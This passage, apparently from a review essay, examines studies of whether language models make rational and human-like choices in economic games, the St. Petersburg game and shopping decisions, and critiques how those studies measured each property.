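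Even this ranking is uncertain, because the models' figures may contain the same mistake. A model that always chose the first college would keep a job there every time and never keep a job at the other college. Comparing those two shares, 100% and 0%, would give an h of 3.14, the highest possible value, even though the model had no status quo bias. This could explain the high figures for the college choice at levels 1 and 2, since the first college is far more prestigious.

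The predictions of individual choices don't depend on h. Pilli and Nallur score them with a measure they call precision. As the instructions became stronger from level 1 to level 3, GPT-5's precision rose from 53.2% to 59.5% and then 61.5%, while GPT-4.1's went from 67.5% to 68.5% and then fell to 55.3%. If precision means the share of correct predictions, both models did worse at every level than always predicting the majority's choice in each condition, which would be right 69.7% of the time. Replacing the participants' replies with random text barely lowered the scores, so the models seem to have learned little about individuals from their conversations.

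The experiment is less informative about rationality because none of the three choices has a correct answer. Keeping a job, for example, can be sensible if moving is costly.

### A reminder to be human

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested a much smaller change of wording. Ten models made offers in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The original prompt told the models to respond as if they were human, and a second version repeated the instruction near the end.

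The human comparison is a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, in which people offered 19% on average. Its instructions, which the models also received, pointed out that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. The table adds the estimated effect of the reminder to each model's average offer, so the last column is approximate:

| Model | Offer without reminder | Effect of reminder, in points | Offer with reminder |
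|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | +30 | 36% |
| Opus 4.1 | 20% | +21 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | +15 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | +8 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | +5 | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | +3 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | +1 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0 | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | −3 | 26% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | −7 | 30% |

The reminder raised most models' offers, but it moved only four of the ten clearly closer to the human average of 19% (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Sonnet 4.5) and moved another four further away. Opus 4.1 almost exactly matched the human average before the reminder, which roughly doubled its offers. Sonnet 4.5 came closer on average but offered exactly 30% every time, whereas offers from a group of people would vary.

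Five of the models that raised their offers ended up between 36% and 41%. Polachek and colleagues note that people in ultimatum experiments usually offer about 40%, so these models may have moved towards the typical published result. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in one chain of reasoning that people tend to offer 30 to 40%. The reminder worked well when judged against the usual 40%, but Andersen and colleagues' participants are the better comparison because they read nearly the same instructions as the models.

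A higher offer can be the rational choice, even for a proposer who cares only about money. Suppose that responders accept an offer of 10% half of the time and an offer of 40% 95% of the time. The low offer earns the proposer an average of 0.5 × 90 = 45% of the sum, and the high one earns 0.95 × 60 = 57%. The best offer depends on how often responders reject each amount, but Polachek and colleagues did not have responders answer the models' offers.

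### Payoff maximisation and rationality

The dictator game removes the threat of rejection, so a proposer who cares only about money should give nothing. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a version in which the other player can refuse the offer, but the proposer keeps everything after a refusal. Most of the ten models they tested often offered close to half.

Giving money away can still be rational. Cook and colleagues describe the value of offering a share p of the money with a version of a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

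v(p) = (1 − p) − a × max(1 − 2p, 0) − b × max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the proposer keeps, the second is her dislike of having more than the other player, and the third is her dislike of having less. If she is offering less than half, each extra percentage point she gives costs her 1 point of money but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2a to her. She should therefore give half if a is above ½ and nothing if it is below.

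| Proposer | Value of giving nothing | Value of giving half | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | nothing |
| a = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | nothing |
| a = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | half |

All three proposers maximise utility, but the last one doesn't maximise her own payoff. Sharing can also be consistent. GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent when Chen and colleagues had it divide money with a stranger. Cook and colleagues estimated *a* at between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with enough variation to fit the formula. They cite a value of about 0.4 for people, so most of the models seem to dislike inequality much more than people do.

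Payoff maximisation is the right standard when a prompt states it as the goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% when told that it was Player A, but only about 1% when asked to advise Player A. Only the advice prompt included the objective of getting as many points as possible for Player A, so the model may simply have followed that goal. Cook and colleagues instead treat the difference as an effect of perspective.

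### Hiding the social context

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a landlord decides how large a discount to offer a tenant, and in another, someone sells leftover yen to an acquaintance. The payoffs have the same structure as before, so a discount of zero earns the most. These are estimated offers for small sums, without a request for reasons:

| Model | Sharing game | Landlord | Yen |
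|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 23% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The disguises usually moved the models towards maximising their own payoff, but Phi 4 was just as generous with the yen, and Gemma 3 became more generous as a landlord. In another version, where a trader offers a discount to an institutional buyer, both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

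Lower offers in the disguised versions don't show that the models became more rational. The same concern for fairness can lead someone to share money equally with a stranger but give a bank no discount. People also give less when the other person seems more distant, so the lower offers may even be human-like, but Cook and colleagues didn't give the disguised versions to people. They suggest that the disguises work partly by stopping models from recognising a famous experiment. If so, some of the models' generosity in the original version was recall of published results.

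Personas had much less effect. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 detailed descriptions of fictional Americans. Differences between the personas explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% in the other six models analysed. Playing an accountant changed Mistral Small 3.1's explanation more than its decision. It offered 45% and justified the offer in an accountant's language.

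Changing activations worked better. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that separated "You are a rationally optimizing agent" from "You are a fair and equitable agent", and shifting the activations towards the first prompt lowered the models' offers. This contrast wrongly makes fairness the opposite of rationality. The experiment shows that researchers can change a model's preferences by making it more selfish.

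In a second task, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer each day and can accept it permanently or wait. A consistent worker accepts wages above some threshold and rejects those below it, and larger models usually did this. From the thresholds, Cook and colleagues estimated how much each model valued tomorrow's income relative to today's. For Phi 4, this was about 0.58 when the task was presented as selling a financial asset and 0.20 when it was presented as a job search. For Mistral Small 3.1, it was 0.18 for the asset sale and 0.64 for the job search. Valuing tomorrow's income so little could be a legitimate preference, but the instruction in the job-search prompt was to maximise lifetime income. By that standard, a model that heavily discounts tomorrow's income is making a mistake, even if its threshold is consistent.

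### The studies compared

None of these studies measured both properties on the same answers:

| Study | Prompt or change | Rationality | Human-likeness | Both on the same answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | fear prompt | axiom scores fell modestly, averaged over four emotions | right direction, but gambling almost disappeared | no |
| Tak and colleagues | fear through activations | axiom scores fell modestly, averaged over four emotions | right direction and more gradual, but less reliable | no |
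| Pilli and Nallur | answer naturally as a human | not measured | slightly closer than with the basic prompt | no |
| Pilli and Nallur | be highly susceptible to biases | not measured | GPT-4.1 overshot | no |
| Polachek and colleagues | reminder to respond as a human | not measured | four models closer, four further away, two almost unchanged | no |
| Cook and colleagues | disguised dictator game | own payoff usually rose, consistency not tested | no human answers to the disguised versions | no |
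| Cook and colleagues | personas in the dictator game | little change except in Gemma 3's payoff | not measured | no |

Tak and colleagues' bets could be used to measure both how rational a model's answers are and how human-like they are. A model that accepts an even chance of winning $8 or losing $7 should also accept an even chance of winning $9 or losing $7, so researchers could count how often its answers break this rule. They could also compare the answers with those of people in a 2016 experiment by Schulreich and colleagues, which used similar bets to test the effect of fear. The bets would need a wider range, with some prizes many times larger than the possible loss. Otherwise, a model that rejects every bet would pass the consistency check, and researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed them.

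## Whether human-looking answers follow human patterns

A model that gives a human answer to one problem may stop doing so when the problem changes. An outcome match is agreement between a model's answer and people's answers on a single problem. A pattern match is agreement between the ways their answers change from one version of a problem to another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people and models on three versions of a test for the less-is-more effect, which occurs when people rate an option more highly after it gets slightly worse. These are some of the average answers:

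| Respondent | Version A | Version B | Version C | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.06 | 2.89 | 2.86 | +0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.97 | −0.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.79 | +1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 2.12 | 3.94 | 3.55 | +1.82 |

DeepSeek V3.1 matched people almost exactly on version A, but its answers fell where people's rose. Answers from gpt-oss-120b were too high on every version but changed by about as much as people's. Qwen 2.5 Max matched people on version A, and its answers moved in the same direction as people's but more than twice as far.

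A single human-looking answer is weak evidence about how a model reached it, because many processes lead to the same answer. Suppose a model that weighs risks as people do would make a modest bid for a gamble 95% of the time, and a model that repeats typical human numbers would do so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a modest bid multiplies the odds that the model is the first kind rather than the second by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Changing the gamble can distinguish the two kinds if their bids would change differently.

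Matching a human pattern can also be misleading if rational choosers show the same pattern. In the Cambridge Gambling Task that Li and colleagues used, Gemini 1.5 Pro bet noticeably more in the safest rounds, as people do, but a player with logarithmic utility would too. The most informative patterns are those that people show and rational choosers don't.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 if it first comes up on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average winnings are

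½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A player who maximised average winnings would pay any price to play, but people usually offer only a few dollars.

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained such low offers by arguing that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, then the expected utility of playing for free, for someone with no other money, is

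½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = ln 2 × (½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

This is also the utility of a sure $4. Someone with wealth W should pay at most the price c that solves

Σ (1/2ⁿ) × ln(W − c + 2ⁿ) = ln W.

The answer is $7.79 for someone with $100, $14.24 for someone with $10,000, and $20.88 for a millionaire. A low bid is therefore rational under one of the oldest forms of expected utility theory, and human-like as well.

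In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a game of chance. The models, almost all released in 2025 or 2026, could reply only with a number. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10; at 0, 25 did, with a median of $20. Huang and colleagues treat these bids as human-like outcomes, but not as evidence that the models reason about risk as people do.

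Even the models' bids match people's only loosely. In a 2009 experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, people's median bid was $1.50 for a game with prizes half as large. Their bids rose in proportion to the prizes, so the equivalent here is about $3, less than a third of the models' lower median. The models may also have copied their bids from the prompt, which gives 10, 20 and 100 as example replies. Both medians are among these numbers.

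### Four changes to the game

Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways and gave each model one of three labels for each change. A *human-like* profile is a moderate change in the direction that earlier research led them to expect from people. A *computationally rational* profile goes straight to a mathematical limit, such as the average winnings or all the money available. A *conditionally rational* profile avoids the limit but doesn't change in the expected way. These are the numbers of models with each label at a temperature of 0.7:

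| Change | Human-like | Computationally rational | Conditionally rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | bid falls: 0 | bid is $21: 26 | 2 |
| 100 plays with $10,000, compared with one play with $100 | bid rises but stays below $100: 6 | bid is $100 per play: 13 | 9 |
| Wealth of $100 or $10,000 | bid rises with wealth, but not to everything: 5 | bids everything: 13 | 10 |
| Low-, middle- or high-paid job | bid rises at each step: 6 | infinite or extreme bid: 0 | 22 |

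The shortened game pays $21 on average. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to that average. The last $1 comes from the 1/2²⁰ chance that heads never comes up, in which case the player wins 2²⁰ dollars.

The bids for the shortened game are strong evidence that the models' first bids did not come from a human-like process, since people in the 2009 experiment bid about the same whether or not the game had a limit. But the models' two bids are often not rational together either. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is irrational to bid $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one. Because the median bid for the full game was $10, at least 11 models must have bid $10 or less for it and still been labelled computationally rational on the shortened game. Someone who always maximised average winnings would bid $21 for the shortened game but pay any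 price for the full one.

Huang and colleagues' choice of models may have made bids of $21 more common. They left out models that could not correctly calculate the expected value of the original game, including Llama 3 70B, one of Bini and colleagues' four large benchmark models. The 28 models they kept are therefore all good at this kind of calculation.

Bidding $100 per play when the game can be repeated is rational only for someone who cares about average winnings alone. She would spend her whole $10,000 on 100 games and win it back less than 2% of the time, because almost all of the game's average value comes from prizes so rare that she would probably never see them.

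### What the human-like label measures

The rules for the human-like label fit some rational choosers better than they fit people. Consider one chooser with logarithmic utility and another who bids the median prize, which is conventionally $3 because half of all games pay $2 and the other half pay $4 or more. Bidding the median is the explanation that best fitted the human bids in the 2009 experiment. If bids are in whole dollars, Huang and colleagues' rules would give these labels:

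| Change | Logarithmic utility | Bids the median prize |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | conditionally rational | conditionally rational |
| 100 plays | human-like | human-like |
| More wealth | human-like | conditionally rational |
| Better-paid job | human-like | conditionally rational |

To count as human-like, the bid must fall when the game is shortened. For a chooser with logarithmic utility and $100 of wealth, it falls by only about a hundredth of a cent. A chooser who bids the median doesn't lower her bid, and people in the 2009 experiment hardly changed theirs when the game ended after anywhere between 3 and 15 tosses. The rule therefore excludes an unchanged bid, even though that is the best-supported human response.

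The rule for repeated play has a different problem, because it changes wealth and the number of plays at the same time. The chooser with logarithmic utility raises her bid from $7.79 to about $14, but she would also bid about $14 for a single play if she had $10,000. A model could therefore get the human-like label by responding to wealth and ignoring repetition. People do bid more per play when they can play more often, so the expected direction is right, but a fair test would keep wealth the same.

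The occupation test is very sensitive to rounding. The model plays an agricultural sorter, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager in Washington, where average annual pay for these jobs is $37,007, $118,886 and $235,283 respectively. If wealth equals a year's pay, a chooser with logarithmic utility would bid about $16, $18 and $19. Rounded to the nearest $10, all three bids become $20, and the model would be labelled conditionally rational. The 22 models with that label may therefore include some that responded sensibly to income but gave round numbers.

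Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they took the human patterns from earlier research and did not give the same questions to people. Ge and colleagues showed that this is feasible by giving people the same gambles as their models. Excluding people who averaged less than 8 seconds per question did not significantly change their results. With human answers to the same questions, Huang and colleagues could have compared the size of each change as well as its direction, without deciding in advance what a human would do.

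The central finding holds despite these problems, because bids that more than double when the game gets worse aren't human-like under any of these standards. But the counts of human-like profiles are much less reliable, and they matter for the experiments in which Huang and colleagues tried to make models more human-like.

### "Imagine you are a human"

Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" to the question made some profiles more human-like. Each of the 28 models has four profiles, so there are 112 in total:

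| Temperature and prompt | Human-like | Conditionally rational | Computationally rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, original | 13 | 46 | 53 |
| 0, human cue | 27 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.7, original | 17 | 43 | 52 |
| 0.7, human cue | 22 | 48 | 42 |

At a temperature of 0, 73 profiles kept a label other than human-like after the cue, and 11 stayed human-like. Another 23 moved towards the human-like label, of which 16 reached it and 7 moved from computationally to conditionally rational. Five moved away from it. The cue had little effect on the original game, where it raised 7 models' bids, lowered 4 and left 17 unchanged.

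At a temperature of 0.7, the number of computationally rational profiles fell by 10 while the number of human-like profiles rose by 5. These changes aren't good evidence that the two properties can be partly separated, because a profile can't have both labels and only one extreme kind of choice counts as fully rational. A model that started to bid like someone with logarithmic utility would usually move towards the human-like label without becoming less rational.

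Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that puts the expected value first. They say in one place that the prompt gives the model this value, but in the template the model has to calculate it and then state its highest bid. Without the human cue, this prompt raised the number of computationally rational profiles at a temperature of 0 from 53 to 67. The largest increase was for repeated play, from 15 models to 22. Most of the prompt's effect was outside the original game, where 23 models still gave finite bids and the median was $10.

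Asking for the calculation also made the human cue more effective. With both instructions, 41 profiles moved towards the human-like label at a temperature of 0, compared with 23 for the cue alone. The difference was largest for the shortened game, where the number rose from 1 to 14. The reply format may be one reason. The original prompt allows only one number, while the longer one has separate lines for the expected value and the bid, so a model can report $21 as the expected value and still give a different, human-like bid. Huang and colleagues could test this by keeping both lines but telling the model the expected value.

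The evidence on training is weaker because it comes from only three pairs of Qwen models, with one model in each pair trained to follow instructions. At a temperature of 0, 8 of the trained models' 42 profiles were computationally rational and 5 were human-like, compared with 17 and 2 for the untrained models. At 0.7, the trained models had fewer of both. That training therefore seems to have reduced extreme bids, but whether it made the models more human-like depends on the temperature.

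### The same choices for different reasons

People also pay more attention to some features of a choice than to others, depending on the context. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do the same, using a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase she is making, based on similar purchases in the past. If she sees it as a treat, she gives more weight to quality. If she sees it as a practical purchase, she gives more weight to price. She values a product with quality q and price p at

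u = α_Q × q − α_P × p,

where α_Q and α_P are the weights she gives to quality and price.

Suppose a premium jar of jam scores 20 points higher on quality than a standard one, and the shopper gives quality a weight of 0.1 and price a weight of 0.6. Thinking of the jam as a treat could change the weights to 0.2 and 0.4. It could also leave them alone and simply add a fixed bonus of 3 to the premium jam. The table gives the premium jam's value minus the standard jam's:

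| How the shopper chooses | Premium costs $5 more | Premium costs $9 more |
|---|---|---|
| Practical purchase | −1.0 | −3.4 |
| Treat, weights change | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Treat, fixed bonus | +2.0 | −0.4 |

When the premium jam costs $5 more, thinking of a treat leads the shopper to buy it under either explanation. When it costs $9 more, only a shopper whose weights changed still buys it. Varying the price can therefore distinguish the explanations, but matching the outcome at a single price can't.

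Sun and colleagues therefore built a set of about 140,000 choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products, from chef's knives to dish soap. They varied prices, quality and context, and gave the choices to 12 models. Each of the five kinds of contextual cue had one version that suggested pleasure and one that suggested practicality. In one kind, the shopper had either earned a small reward or was making an ordinary purchase.

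Every model chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cues than with the practical ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The reward cue had the largest effect, raising the share of premium choices by 248% relative to its practical counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had the smallest effect, raising the share by 36%. Models already leaned towards premium products without any cue, so most of the gap came from practical cues making them choose cheaper ones.

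The weights changed much less consistently. Sun and colleagues could estimate them for ten models, which gives 50 combinations of model and cue:

| Effect of the pleasure cue | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as predicted | 26% |
| More sensitive to price and less sensitive to quality | 12% |
| More sensitive to both, or less sensitive to both | 62% |

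If the direction of each change were a coin toss, 25% of combinations would fit the prediction, so 26% is little support for the theory. But the other shares differ from the 25% and 50% that coin tosses would produce. The cues often seem to have made models either more responsive to both features or less responsive to both. All ten models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so incoherent choices don't explain this pattern.

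The test may also be stricter than the theory. The choice between price and quality depends on the ratio α_Q/α_P, which should be higher for a treat. If the weight on quality rose from 1 to 3 and the weight on price from 1 to 1.5, the ratio would double from 1 to 2, but the combination would still fail the test because the model became more sensitive to price. Some of the 62% may fit the theory's main prediction, and Sun and colleagues could check this by estimating the change in the ratio.

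A fixed bonus doesn't fully explain the results either. Cues had less effect when a model had strongly preferred one option without them, and the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical nor clearly for pleasure. Sun and colleagues also tested a question with no cue by putting eight other shopping problems before it, with no choices shown. The average share of premium choices was 49% when all eight problems had practical cues and 74% when all eight had pleasure cues. This fits the theory's account of how people classify a purchase, even if the weights don't then change as the theory predicts.

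However, the models may have been giving good advice. The prompts describe a shopper who asks which option to choose. In one practical cue, she wants to replace a worn knife "without overpaying", and in another she is browsing a page sorted by price. A human adviser would also recommend a cheaper knife, and it would be odd to call this a bias. Both cues refer to price, although Sun and colleagues write that the cues never mention price or quality. They do acknowledge that the models may have inferred what the user wanted.

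### If the theory is wrong about people

People may not change their weights as Bordalo and colleagues' theory predicts. Sun and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the theory, and they did not give their questions to people. If people also failed to change both weights in most cases, the models' failure would be evidence that they resemble people. Patterns that are stable on average can also vary greatly between people, so it may be too strict to expect the predicted pattern from every combination of model and cue.

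This is a serious objection to the claim that models and people choose in different ways, but it doesn't show that the models' pattern is human-like. Sun and colleagues also cite studies in which people's sensitivity to price depended on the occasion, so part of the prediction has support independent of the theory. When they averaged across the five cues, only four of the ten models showed the predicted changes. Giving people the same price and quality variations would settle whether this is unusual.

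If people reliably change their answers in some way and a model doesn't, something about how they choose must differ. Matching changes are weaker evidence, because the model and people may still have reached their answers through different processes. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest examining and altering models' internal representations, which would give more direct evidence about how context affects a choice.

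### Limited computation

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation for why models and people play games differently. People can't fully work out the best strategy in most games, so they use shortcuts. Teo describes their play as the standard game-theoretic answer plus a correction:

human answer = standard answer + δ.

In the ultimatum game, the standard answer for someone who cares only about money is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. According to Teo, this gap, δ, exists because human computation is limited. A language model doesn't have the same limits in a famous game because it can reproduce the solution from its training data, so its own δ should be close to zero.

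Teo has two replies to the objection that models can reason for themselves or act human on request. A model told to be fair or afraid of losses reproduces examples of such behaviour from its training data, without having the limits that cause it in people. A model that reasons step by step does compute, but it is limited by its computing budget and the length of text it can process. People, by contrast, usually think only one or two steps ahead in strategic games, even when they have plenty of time and something to write on.

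The account fits beauty-contest games well, where models pick numbers closer to the equilibrium than people do, but it fits sharing and cooperation much less well. In the usual one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the standard answer is never to cooperate. Yet Teo's own review includes a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The model was further from the standard answer than people were, even though many textbooks give that answer.

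Training data contain famous human answers as well as famous solutions. A model could reproduce either, so the theory needs to explain which one it will give. The St. Petersburg game shows this problem, although it is not a strategic game. Most models bid low in the famous version and moved to the calculated average when Huang and colleagues shortened the game. Teo's account more naturally predicts the calculated answer in the famous version and larger departures from it in the unfamiliar one.

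Sun and colleagues' results also complicate any explanation of context sensitivity based on limited attention or computing power. If those limits caused the sensitivity, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce it. But Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, and step-by-step reasoning made Qwen 3 8B and 14B more sensitive. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, so size had no consistent effect.

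Teo's paper contains no new experiment, but it does propose tests that could prove the account wrong. They ask whether departures from the standard answer:

- depend on features of the game, such as the stakes or who the opponent is
- lean in the direction that a human tendency such as loss aversion would predict
- depend on earlier rounds when players repeat a game
- stay stable across at least five rewordings of the same problem

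If models produced departures with all these features in famous games, without being prompted to act human, that would be strong evidence against Teo's account. Teo also predicts that people will depart from the standard answer by at least half a standard deviation more against a named opponent than against an anonymous group, and that models won't show this difference. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same contest and changing only what they know about their opponents.
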